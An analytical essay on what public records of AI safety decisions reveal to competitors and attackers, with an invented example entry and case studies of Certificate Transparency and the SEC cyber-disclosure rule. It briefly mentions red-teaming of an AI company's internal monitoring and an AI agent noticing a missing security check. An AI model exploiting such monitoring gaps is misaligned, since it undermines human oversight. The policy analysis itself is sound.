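# What publishing AI safety decisions reveals to competitors and attackers

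## What a record of AI safety decisions contains and who reads it

An AI safety decision record is a public, dated log of an AI company's safety decisions and its reasons for them. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide largely for themselves when a new model is safe enough to release, who may use it and how closely to guard it against theft. These decisions affect people outside the company, and a decision record lets them see what the company decided and compare it with what the company had promised.

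Much of this material is already public, but in separate documents. AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. They also publish system cards, which accompany new models and describe their test results and protections. If all this is gathered into one public log, anyone can read it, so a rival can learn when a competing model will arrive and an attacker can learn which defences are weak.

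### Four kinds of entry

A deployment decision is a decision to release a model, restrict it, delay it or use it internally. A dangerous-capability result is a finding that a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as discovering serious security flaws in other people's software. A risk acceptance is a recorded decision to go ahead even though a known risk remains. A security exception is a recorded permission not to meet a security requirement, usually for a set time or a particular system.

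One announcement can contain several of these. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited software flaws far better than earlier models. It gave the model to a selected group of large US firms for defensive work and said it would not make it generally available. The announcement included both a dangerous-capability result and a deployment decision. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), discussed below, examines its effects.

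Decisions about internal use belong in the record too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in its 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that thieves can steal a model, and employees can misuse it, long before its release. A log entry may be the public's only sign that an unreleased model exists.

In ordinary risk management, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses the risk, and only then decides whether to accept it. A company that skips the first step can call any result acceptable. Most AI companies skip it or come close. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks, and every one got less than 25% for defining how much risk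 the company would tolerate.

### The case for publishing

A company promises in its framework to take certain steps before it releases a dangerous model. Supporters of a public record argue that outsiders can hold the company to that promise only if they can see what it did. With a dated log, they can compare the company's actions with its promise and notice when it later rewrites an entry or loosens a rule. Supporters also argue that a company will decide more carefully if it expects people to look.

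Comparing a company's decisions with its safety framework is useful only to the extent that the framework makes clear commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best framework, Anthropic's, scored 34%. Many frameworks hedge drastic steps such as pausing development with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", so nobody can show that a company has broken such a commitment. A decision record doesn't make this wording more precise, but it gives examples of how the company applies it. Once a company has written that it accepted a particular risk for particular reasons, readers know one thing it means by "acceptable" and can ask why the next decision differs.

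On later edits the argument is stronger. Some commitments weakened from one version of a framework to the next without clear justification, and Stelling and colleagues observe that, without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Dated entries help with this, provided the company cannot quietly alter old ones. (A hash commitment, a short code published now that later proves a document has not changed, is one safeguard.)

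The claim that scrutiny improves decisions has the weakest support. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. This is suggestive at best, because an employee facing an auditor is in a different position from a company facing the public. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that scrutiny could make decisions worse, because a company that must publish what it finds may prefer not to look too closely.

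Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes the new laws on safety frameworks, including California's SB 53, for leaving verification to the companies themselves. A log that a company writes about itself is open to the same criticism. Even so, a false entry gives regulators, journalists and former employees a written statement they can later contradict, which they would not have if the company published nothing.

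Some outsiders already use published material to grade AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Companies can therefore earn credit for publishing as well as for the conduct they describe, but a poor grade may reflect a lack of published information as much as carelessness.

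### One invented entry and its readers

Suppose that an imaginary AI company publishes this entry on 3 March:

> 1. We will release Model K to paying customers on 14 April.
> 2. In tests, Model K found serious flaws in widely used software. Our filters stop most requests for help finding such flaws, but not all. We accept the remaining risk.
> 3. Until 30 June, copying model weights on the Halden cluster does not require the usual approval from two employees, because we are replacing the approval software there.

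A cluster is a large group of linked computers. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The first line records a deployment decision, the second combines a dangerous-capability result with a decision to accept the risk, and the third records a security exception.

| | Customer | Regulator | Rival | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release on 14 April | When to plan a switch to the new model | Whether the company left time for the tests its framework requires | Six weeks' notice, enough to bring a launch forward | When a new tool becomes available |
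| Accepted cyber risk | That strangers may soon use the model against the customer's own software | That the company knew of the risk and went ahead | How capable the model is, and what level of protection a competitor considers sufficient | That the filters leak, though not how |
| Access rule waived at Halden | A reason to ask how the company protects customers' data | A departure from a stated rule, with an end date to check | Perhaps where the company keeps its best models | Which site to attack, which control is missing and how long the gap will last |

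How useful each line is depends on who reads it. The release date is very useful to a rival but nearly useless to a thief. The waiver helps a thief much more than a rival, unless the rival is also willing to steal. The regulator can use all three lines, and could use them just as well if the company sent them privately, a practice known as confidential reporting. Customers need the cyber warning so they can act on it, but there are too many of them to tell in confidence.

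### How information escapes

The table covers only leaks from what is stated explicitly, which are the most obvious kind. A company can deal with these by redacting the cluster's name or the whole third line. Information can also leak in three other ways that are harder to prevent.

The timing of entries can reveal information even if a company has redacted all their text. If the company always logs a deployment decision about six weeks before a launch, a rival who sees a new entry can estimate the launch date. A sudden gap in a regular log may be just as informative.

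Inference by exclusion means using what a statement omits or lists as unaffected to work out what was withheld. Suppose the company has three clusters, Halden, Arden and Corrie, and tries to be discreet by writing, "One site is exempt until 30 June. Arden and Corrie are unaffected." The second sentence, which the company probably added to reassure people, reveals that the exempt site is Halden.

Entries that are harmless on their own can reveal sensitive information when aggregated. Suppose the company mentions in January that it trained Model K at Halden. In March it reports, without naming a site, that it is replacing the approval software on the cluster where it trained Model K. Neither entry would trouble a careful reviewer who saw it alone, but together they reveal that the approval software on a cluster at Halden is being replaced. The standard example of this problem comes from data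 privacy. AOL and Netflix both released user data they believed was anonymous, and outsiders identified some of the users. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) recounts how organisations became warier of publishing such data only after people had demonstrated the attacks. Somebody therefore has to check each new entry in a decision record against every earlier one, and against whatever else the public can find, such as job advertisements and planning applications. That is a lot of work, and the reviewer will sometimes miss a connection.

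### Swire's model

Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, which contradicts the wartime poster slogan that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor and formerly the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to reconcile the two in a 2004 article, which the Cybersecurity Wiki summarises on its page *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. Swire asks how far a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how far it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. The answers to these two questions give four cases.

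| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Publishing the location of a minefield belongs in the military box, because it shows the enemy where to step without teaching the army anything. Publishing the code of a widely used program usually belongs in the open-source box, because outside programmers find and fix its flaws.

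A disclosure most often moves from one box to another because of how easily attackers can try again. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the same ideas, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it or sees a friend fall in can avoid it next time and tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore protects well against a first attack but poorly against repeated ones, and much of computer security consists of defences that strangers can test many times in a few hours.

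Under this test, the second line of the invented entry falls near the open-source box. Anyone with an account will be able to probe Model K's filters repeatedly from 14 April, with little effort or expense, so attackers would soon discover for themselves that the filters leak. The line therefore helps them little, but it gives software makers six weeks' warning to look for flaws in their own products. If the company had described the kinds of request that get past the filters, the line would have moved down towards information sharing, where disclosure helps both attackers and defenders and the sensible course is to tell a limited group.

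The waiver at Halden, by contrast, belongs in the military box. An outsider cannot easily test whether one cluster enforces a two-person rule, because each attempt means getting into the network or the building, and a failed attempt may raise an alarm. Publishing the waiver would not help the defence either, since the company already knows about the gap and nobody outside can install its approval software. However, everyone who works at Halden presumably knows that the rule is off, so secrecy does not protect against a dishonest employee.

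The release date has little weight in the model because disclosing it makes nobody much safer or less safe. Swire's 2006 follow-up, summarised in the Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, addresses this kind of secret by treating the security and competitive motives for secrecy as largely independent. Companies have some reason to present competitive secrecy as security, since security is a more respectable reason for withholding a date than fear of a rival's launch. Swire had already argued in 2001 that firms with monopoly power will tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society. A record that gave a reason for each redaction would make it harder for companies to present one motive as the other.

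Aitel (2004), writing from the security firm Immunity, disputed Swire's comparison of computers with minefields. Aitel called its central conclusion "simply wrong" and, to show why, asked whether you would know if someone hacked you today and whether you would know if someone stole your chair. The objection has merit, and it makes publishing the Halden waiver look worse. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so if the company disclosed the gap and somebody used it, the company might never find out.

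### What the enemy may know

A long-standing rule in computer security dates to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an enemy should be able to steal a military cipher system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later restated the rule as "The enemy knows the system being used", a maxim that appears in the longer version of *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. Designers who follow it keep only a key secret, such as a password, and assume that everything else will become public.

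*Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire on the blog of Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP), explains why keys make better secrets than designs. An organisation can use different keys at different times and places, so one leak does limited damage. It can also calculate how much effort an attacker would need to guess a random key, which it can't do for a design.

The two-person rule is a design the company can publish safely, because a thief who knows about it still has to corrupt or deceive two people. Similarly, Charnock and colleagues say that an account of how an AI company trains its models to behave will generally not reveal specific vulnerabilities, but details of a particular monitoring system could.

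The waiver differs from both a design and a key because it reveals that the design is not in force at one place for four months. The company cannot replace it in a few minutes as it would a stolen password. The nearest comparison is an exception that CITP allows, the troopship crossing an ocean. The navy cannot encrypt a ship, so it has to keep the route secret. The route stops mattering much once the ship has docked, as the waiver does once the rule is back in force on 1 July. The company could then publish the third line in full at little risk, and a regulator or journalist could still ask why it had left the gap open for so long.

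A strict follower of Kerckhoffs would say the company is asking the wrong question, because hiding the gap does not close it. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding how a system works can make an attacker's job harder, but they object to obscurity as the main protection because it gives a false sense of security. If only other people's ignorance protects the weights at Halden until June, the company should move the weights or find another control. This seems like the right advice for the company, but it does not make the line any safer to publish on 3 March.

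### Evidence from software flaws

Most of the evidence on how much disclosure helps attackers comes from software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study in the journal Information Systems Research, compared flaws disclosed fully to the public with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack.

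Mosk studied a case that looks more encouraging. Firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as fast as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%, but this is less informative because a good part of the fall must come from the larger total.

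The two findings are compatible because the journal study compares ways of announcing a flaw, whereas Mosk looks at firms that found more flaws in their own products and controlled the repair. He could not observe whether users installed the patches. Together, the findings suggest that disclosure is fairly safe when a fix exists and whoever discloses the flaw can deliver it. The Halden waiver meets neither condition until 30 June.

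Secrecy may be losing value anyway. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on releasing AI models, argues that as AI drives the cost of finding flaws towards zero, attackers will find them with or without disclosure, and the defender's only remaining advantage will be having the newest model first. The argument applies well to flaws in code, which a machine can search, but less clearly to a temporary staffing rule, which isn't in any code an attacker can download. An AI agent already inside the network might still notice the missing check.

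### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Hall and colleagues ask what AI can learn from the security community's experience with openness. One habit they recommend is stating exactly what a system does not protect against. A risk acceptance does this when the company writes it honestly, as in the second line of the invented entry.

They also recommend inviting outsiders to look for faults, on the open-source principle that enough eyes will find any bug. This principle applies less fully to a decision record, because reviewers need access to the system, and a reader of the log cannot examine Halden. With access, even one reviewer can be enough. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an invited expert, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities that readers of a public entry could not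 have found.

Some details in a record of AI safety decisions have no good parallel in security, such as the numerical measures developers often use to build and judge AI systems. Hall and colleagues note that publishing a measure makes it easier to game. If the company's entry had named the exact cyber test and pass mark that decided the release, the team building the next model and every rival would know what to aim for. But outsiders cannot judge the decision without knowing the test.

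It is also less clear who should be told first. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker first and the public later. With Model K, the people at risk are the makers and users of all widely used software, and the company has no practical way to warn them privately.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers borrowed their faith in openness from software without checking whether it fits. Programmers can usually write a patch for a software flaw within weeks and send it out automatically. Many misuses of AI instead exploit ordinary social habits, which can't be patched. Their example is a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People have good reasons to trust a familiar voice and will not easily stop.

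So the second line of the invented entry makes the case for publishing look stronger than it is, because it concerns software, where defenders can do the most with a warning. If the company had instead written that Model K could imitate any customer's voice well enough to fool a bank, fraudsters would have learned just as much, but banks could have done far less about it by 14 April.

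## Certificate Transparency: what a compulsory public log gave attackers

The entry about Model K is invented, so nobody can measure what it would reveal. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, is a real case. Since 2018, Google Chrome has rejected new certificates that don't appear in these logs, and several research teams have studied who reads the logs and what those readers do next.

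### Certificates and the DigiNotar fraud

A website certificate is a file that ties a web address to the cryptographic key of the site's owner. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. When you visit your bank's website, your browser checks that an authority on its built-in list signed the bank's certificate, then sets up an encrypted connection. The browser trusts every authority on the list for every address, so an intruder who breaks into any one of them can make a certificate for someone else's site, then intercept and read what visitors send to it.

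This happened in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on the case, reconstructs the break-in. The intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June, reached the part that held the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and made the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew of and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate covering Google's addresses, which somebody used for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure it had found them all, because DigiNotar generally kept its records on servers the intruder controlled, and somebody had tampered with the records.

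DigiNotar did not disclose the breach publicly until it was forced to. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), someone in Iran tried to log in to Gmail, received a warning about the certificate and posted the warning on a forum. PBS's *Internet security attacks on Google users in Iran went undetected for* (2011) reported that the warning came from an experimental feature in Chrome. A user with a different browser might not have been warned.

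### How the logs work

Google launched Certificate Transparency in 2013 so that finding wrongly issued certificates would depend less on luck. An authority sends each new certificate to one or more public logs, which various companies run. The log returns a signed and dated promise to include the certificate, and the browser later checks for that promise. The logs are append-only. Operators can add entries, but a mathematical structure called a Merkle tree makes it detectable if they change or remove old ones.

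Anyone can read the logs, so the owner of example.com can have a program watch for certificates that name example.com and spot any they didn't request. This doesn't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but it can greatly shorten the time before someone notices. *Certifiably Vulnerable*, by Pletinckx, Nguyen and colleagues, reports that in 2016 Facebook found unwanted certificates for some of its own addresses within an hour. In the DigiNotar case, seven weeks passed between the first false certificate and the public warning.

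Google's *Certificate Transparency* describes how Chrome imposed the requirement in stages. Chrome began in 2015 with certificates for which the authority makes extra checks on the owner's identity, then extended the rule to all publicly trusted certificates issued after 30 April 2018. If a site presents an unlogged certificate, Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning, so certificates from an authority that skips the logs do not work for most of its customers' visitors.

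### Symantec

The best-known certificate authority to get into trouble because of the logs was Symantec, a large American security company. SecurityWeek reported that in September 2015 the logs revealed a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Thawte, one of Symantec's brands, had issued the certificate, and Symantec said it was only for testing.

*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) gives Google's account of what followed. Symantec investigated and admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the address owners' knowledge. Google's staff then found several more questionable certificates using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec did another audit and found 164 more, plus 2,458 for addresses that nobody had ever registered. Even with access to all its own systems, Symantec had missed certificates that outsiders could find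 in a public list.

Reporting only to an auditor might not have worked as well, because the auditor would presumably have started from the same 23 certificates. But Google let Symantec keep its detailed repair plan confidential, asking it to publish only an explanation of each failure and of why it had missed the additional certificates. Google also required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, nearly two years before other authorities had to.

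In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs the certificate-management company SSLMate, found more bad certificates, 108 by his count, according to TechTarget's *Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs*. The investigation that followed uncovered much worse problems. Symantec had allowed several other organisations to issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security deficiencies there, according to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). The logs didn't show any of this, but the bad certificates in them gave people a reason to investigate. Google decided to withdraw Chrome's trust in Symantec's old certificates in stages, and Symantec announced that it would sell the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

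Neither of Google's posts reports that anyone used the Symantec certificates to attack users, so the logs seem to have exposed bad practice before it led to another incident like DigiNotar. Much of the logs' effect came from Google's market power, however. Ayer could find the certificates, but only a browser maker could put an authority out of business for issuing them. Without Chrome's enforcement, the same logs might have done little more than embarrass Symantec.

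### Strangers at the door

Each certificate names at least one web address, so the logs also form a nearly complete list of new websites, including sites whose owners didn't want them noticed yet.

Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, tested who was reading the logs. They created eleven web addresses containing random strings that nobody could guess, and revealed them only by obtaining certificates. Strangers first looked up each address between 73 and 197 seconds after it entered a log, and then connected to nine of the eleven websites within about two hours. Some readers had legitimate reasons. One regular visitor belonged to the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, and the researchers themselves found more than 126,000 likely phishing addresses in the logs, so the logs can also help defenders. But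 one machine, on a network notorious for ignoring complaints, tried 30 different ports, the numbered channels through which a computer offers its services.

Eleven addresses are too few to say much about the mix of visitors. Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis, in *Uninvited Guests*, ran a far larger version over ten weeks from November 2021. They obtained 4,657 certificates for unguessable addresses and received 1.5 million web requests from 31,898 internet addresses. The first request arrived 5.9 minutes after a certificate on average, and sometimes after only 12 seconds.

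They also varied the names. Some included a famous brand, such as PayPal, some hinted at software that attackers look for, such as an administrator's page, and the rest used fruits, vegetables and colours for comparison. Names with brands drew by far the most visitors, but nearly 80% of those visitors made only one request, which looks like security companies checking for fake PayPal sites. Names that hinted at vulnerable software drew more visitors who tried to log in or made plainly hostile requests.

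To judge intentions, Kondracki and colleagues grouped visitors by the set of files they requested, which gave 539 clusters. In 105 of these, almost a fifth, at least one request matched a known malicious pattern, such as an attempt to copy private data or exploit a flaw. The malicious requests came from only 272 internet addresses, under 1% of the total, so most readers of the logs were probably harmless or useful.

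Neither experiment had a control group of identical servers outside the logs. In 2021, Pletinckx and colleagues added one, running servers with logged certificates for 200 days beside otherwise identical servers with home-made certificates that never reached a log. The result depended on how easily attackers could find the servers without the logs. The older internet address system, IPv4, has only about four billion addresses, so scanners can try them all, and both groups received traffic. The newer system, IPv6, has far too many addresses to try them all. On IPv6, the logged server received about 2,700 packets and the unlogged one received none.

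Interest had grown since the 2018 experiment, in which no stranger contacted the decoys over IPv6. The first lookup now came after 23 seconds. Visits also surged whenever the researchers renewed a certificate, every 60 days, so logging exposed a site repeatedly. The extra traffic was still light enough for a cheap server to handle.

### Scanning and breaking in

A scan may come before an attack, but most scans lead to nothing, and none of these experiments recorded a successful attack. Kondracki and colleagues could not have recorded one, because they designed their login services to reject every password. Their web pages also carried a notice explaining the study, and they acknowledge that real software in place of that notice would probably have drawn more hostile requests.

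The experiment happened to be running in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, widely used software for recording events on servers. Attackers around the world rushed to exploit it. The decoy servers received 2,188 requests carrying code aimed at the flaw. Of these, 1,502 went straight to the servers' numerical addresses, which attackers can find without any log, and they began on the day the flaw became public. The other 686 used names listed in the log, began two days later and came from only three sources: two organisations that fight abuse and a machine in Microsoft's network. All three seemed only to be testing whether a server was vulnerable.

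In the one real emergency on record here, attackers made little use of the logs. This is good evidence that they did not need them, though the flaw was so common that it made sense to try every server in the world. An attacker with a flaw in a rarer program would have more use for a list of names that hinted at who was running it.

The logs may help attackers more by showing which sites their owners have neglected. Certificates expire, and a well-run site renews its certificate on time. If a site stays online after its certificate has lapsed, there is a fair chance that nobody is looking after it. Pletinckx and colleagues found about 11 million sites with expired certificates and compared them with an equal number whose certificates were valid. Among the sites that revealed which version of their software they were running, these shares had a version with a known flaw:

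| Software and year of the flaw | Certificate expired | Certificate valid |
|---|---|---|
| Apache, 2018 | 69% | 49% |
| Apache, 2021 | 79% | 73% |
| Nginx, 2018 | 56% | 34% |
| Nginx, 2021 | 89% | 87% |
| WordPress, 2019 | 21% | 12% |

Apache and Nginx are programs that run web servers, and WordPress is a program for building sites. The gap is wide for the older flaws and narrow for the newer ones, as you would expect if the neglected sites had stopped receiving updates years earlier. The researchers compared version numbers with public lists and did not try to break in, so the table measures opportunities for attack. They also tested whether brand-new sites were unusually vulnerable and found that they were not.

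No owner ever announced that a site was neglected. Readers of the log could work it out from an entry that failed to appear.

### What a rival could read

Competitors can read the log too. In *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, Roberts and Levin (2019) searched nearly all known certificates for business secrets, using only the addresses and dates.

The television company Discovery released an app for Samsung televisions in June 2018. Its first certificate for an address containing "samsungtv" dated from October 2017, eight months earlier. A Microsoft security service put customers' names into web addresses, so Roberts and Levin could list more than 4,000 of its customers, including the video-game retailer GameStop. Seven other sites gave every user a separate address with its own certificate. By counting new certificates each day, the researchers could graph how fast each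 site was gaining users.

Roberts and Levin showed that all this information was available, and a competitor would clearly want it. They did not find one that had used it, but a firm that planned its own launch around a rival's certificates would have little reason to say so.

### Why the names stayed visible

Certificate authorities saw the problem early. In April 2014, a draft of the next version of the standard allowed them to black out part of a name, so that a log would show something like "(redacted).example.com", according to *The State of the Redaction Discussion* from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards. Symantec set up a separate log for these entries, but Sleevi (2016), in *Name Redaction*, announced that Chrome would not count them as properly disclosed until someone met the objections. Redaction moved into a separate proposal, *Certificate Transparency*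 (Stradling and Messeri, 2017), which expired that July. In November, Hall (2017) wrote in *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction* that several authorities wanted to revive the work and that it had stalled over "recourse".

Recourse is what the owner of an address can do about a suspicious entry. Suppose the owner of example.com sees a redacted certificate it does not recognise. The certificate might be for another department's new product, or a thief might have obtained it for the company's login page. To find out, the owner has to ask the authority that issued it, which may have made the mistake itself. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, a page of arguments for and against redaction, points out another problem. If whoever requested the certificate can object to revealing the name, a thief can object too, but if they can't, someone who passes as the owner can uncover a legitimate secret.

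Some objections were more practical. Companies might redact everything by default out of misplaced caution. Anyone who came across the full certificate could submit it to a log, and nobody could remove it. One draft replaced the hidden part of a name with a short code computed from it, but an outsider could run likely words through the same calculation until one matched. Finding an eight-digit customer number this way would have taken a few seconds.

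Companies that want to hide a name still have two options, according to Google. For a site that only their own staff use, they can keep the certificate out of the logs and set their own computers to trust it. They can also use a wildcard certificate. A certificate for *.example.com covers every name one level below example.com, so the log shows that the company may have a site there but not its name. According to Mozilla's page, a company can use a wildcard while it tests an unannounced service, then get a certificate with the full name once it announces the service. Discovery could probably have hidden its Samsung project this way, although it might have had to rearrange its addresses, because a wildcard hides only one level.

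Wildcards resemble redaction, but the log still contains the whole certificate. The owner can see exactly which addresses a thief could imitate with it, and knows whether the company ever ordered a wildcard. Wildcards also hide how many new users a site gains, which redaction would not. If one of Roberts and Levin's seven sites had redacted its usernames, the log would still have gained one dated entry for each new user, and a rival could have counted them. With a wildcard, a new user adds no entry. However, a single key then protects many sites, so a thief who copies it can imitate them all.

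### Was a hidden name ever a defence?

Opponents of redaction also criticized the wish to conceal a network's layout. On its page, Mozilla calls this an argument for security through obscurity and notes that names leak in plenty of other ways. Pletinckx and colleagues similarly argue that administrators of neglected sites are responsible for keeping their software up to date, and that the benefits of the logs outweigh their small drawbacks.

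This argument is convincing for a finished, well-maintained site. If strangers can break in once they know the address, keeping it secret was not protecting much. The argument is less convincing for a site still under construction, where a secret name may be the only protection until someone has set the passwords and installed the updates. For such sites, Kondracki and colleagues advise putting all the defences in place before obtaining the certificate.

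The reply does not help Discovery, because the company's secret was the existence of the Samsung app, and good security could not have kept that private once the name was in the log. Kerckhoffs's rule does not help either, because it depends on keeping a key secret and a product plan has no key. Defenders of full logging answer concerns about attackers well, but their answers about competitors are much weaker.

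### From certificates to decisions

An AI company's decision record would resemble these logs in that its entries would be permanent and strangers would read them for reasons the company did not intend. A missing entry could reveal as much as a published one. If the waiver at Halden was due to end on 30 June and no entry in July confirmed that it had, a thief could draw the same conclusion as someone looking at a lapsed certificate.

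A record of AI safety decisions would be much harder to check than a certificate log. Computers produce certificates in huge numbers and in a fixed format. In March 2018 one authority, Let's Encrypt, began logging more than two million a day. The owner of a web address knows which certificates it ordered, so a program can flag any others as suspect. A decision record might contain a few dozen entries a year, written in prose, and outsiders have no list of correct entries to compare them with. If the company wrote that Model K's filters stopped most harmful requests when they stopped only half, the entry would look normal.

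Certificate authorities log every certificate because browsers such as Chrome reject unlogged ones. AI safety records have no equivalent enforcement. A company could leave an awkward decision out of its record and still sell the model, unless a regulator or large customers refused to accept a model without an entry.

Vague wording also hides less in a small record, because there are fewer things it could refer to. A wildcard certificate hides individual hostnames because it could cover any number of them. If the imaginary company wrote "one of our clusters" instead of "Halden", and had only three clusters, a thief would guess correctly one time in three.

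In one respect, though, prose is easier to publish safely than certificates. The owner of a certificate needs to check the same address that an attacker wants to know, so the logs could not hide it without spoiling the check. In the Halden entry, the company can redact only the sensitive part. A citizen who wants to hold the company to its rules needs to know that it waived one, why, and for how long, but doesn't need the name of the cluster. The failure of redaction in certificate logs is therefore a poor reason to forbid it in a decision record. Redaction would still bring back the problem of recourse, because readers would have only the company's word that it had blacked out a name to protect a cluster from thieves and not to hide a mistake from the public.

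## The US rule that companies must disclose serious cyberattacks

An AI company's decision record would be more like the cyberattack disclosures required of companies listed on US stock markets than like certificate logs. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, has required listed companies to announce serious cyberattacks within days and to describe every year how they manage the risk of further attacks. Each company writes its own account and decides which attacks count as serious.

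### What companies must publish

Companies use Form 8-K to report important news that can't wait for the next regular report. Under Item 1.05 of the form, a company that judges a cybersecurity incident to be material has four business days to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and the likely effect on its business. Information is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would think it important in deciding whether to invest. The SEC (2023) refused to set a dollar threshold in its notice adopting the rule, because damage to a company's reputation can matter a great deal to investors and still be hard to measure in dollars.

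The four-day deadline for disclosure starts when the company judges the attack serious, not when the attack happens, so a company could gain time by delaying that judgement. To prevent this, the rule requires the company to decide "without unreasonable delay". A board committee that deliberately postponed its usual meeting would violate this requirement.

Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the content of company reports, requires companies to report each year on their processes for handling material cyber risks, including whether they use outside assessors. They must also explain how the board oversees these risks, which managers are responsible for them, and what relevant expertise those managers have.

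The SEC thought companies were telling investors too little about cyberattacks and telling them too late. In 2021 companies took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and another 80 to disclose it. Until a breach was disclosed, anyone who knew about it, including the attackers, could profit by betting against the company's shares. Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues, whose study the SEC cites, found that in the three days after a company announced an attack, its shares fell by an average of 0.84% relative to similar companies, a loss of about $495 million per attack. One commenter objected that a fixed deadline would make announcements easier to predict and so easier to bet on. The SEC conceded that this would reduce the rule's benefit but doubted that attackers could accurately predict when a company would judge an attack serious enough to disclose.

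### What the SEC cut from its draft

The SEC published a draft in March 2022 and received more than 150 comment letters, many of them warning that the disclosures would help attackers. It then removed or narrowed several requirements.

| Draft, March 2022 | Final rule, July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Whether the attack is still going on, and whether the company has fixed the problem | Not required |
| Whether anyone stole, altered or used data | Only if the company considers it material |
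| Whether the company works to prevent and detect attacks, and whether it has recovery plans | Not required |
| Whether earlier attacks led it to change its security | Not required |
| How it chooses and supervises outside suppliers | Whether it has a process for managing risks from suppliers |
| Which directors have cybersecurity expertise | Not required |

Commenters argued that news of an unrepaired flaw would attract new attacks on the company and on others with the same flaw. Some also feared that hackers would target directors named as cybersecurity experts. The SEC dropped the requirement to name them, but mainly because it decided that managers do most of the cybersecurity work. In the final rule, the SEC added that a company need not disclose technical details that would impede its response.

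Suppose the imaginary company was listed in New York and a thief had used the gap at Halden in May to copy Model K's weights. Under the draft rule, the company would have had to say whether it had fixed the problem, and admitting that it hadn't would have encouraged a second theft. Under the final rule, it would have to report the theft and what it might cost the business, but could leave out the cluster's name and the missing approval rule. Investors would still learn what they needed to value the shares, but they would learn less about whether the company had been careless.

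The SEC would not let companies wait to disclose an attack until they had contained it. It accepted that early disclosure might tip off the attackers, but judged that investors' need for the information outweighed that risk. It also pointed out that some companies already disclosed attacks they were still fighting.

The SEC also had to decide what a company without any written security policies should say. Some commenters wanted such companies to admit it, but one objected that attackers would then single them out. The SEC avoided the question by asking companies to describe their processes, "if any". It explained that investors could draw their own conclusions when a company reported a serious cyber risk but described no process for managing it. Attackers can infer the same things from the omission as easily as investors can.

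The draft would also have made companies report small incidents that became material when added together. Companies objected that they would have to track every trivial event, and the SEC dropped the requirement. But it defined an incident to include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", so that a company couldn't avoid the rule by counting one long attack as several small ones. A decision record would need a similar definition, or an AI company could keep a large risk off the record by accepting it in small pieces.

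### Delays for national security

A company can postpone an Item 1.05 filing if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can allow a delay of up to 30 days, then up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can allow up to 60 more days, but only for national security. After that, the SEC would have to grant any more time.

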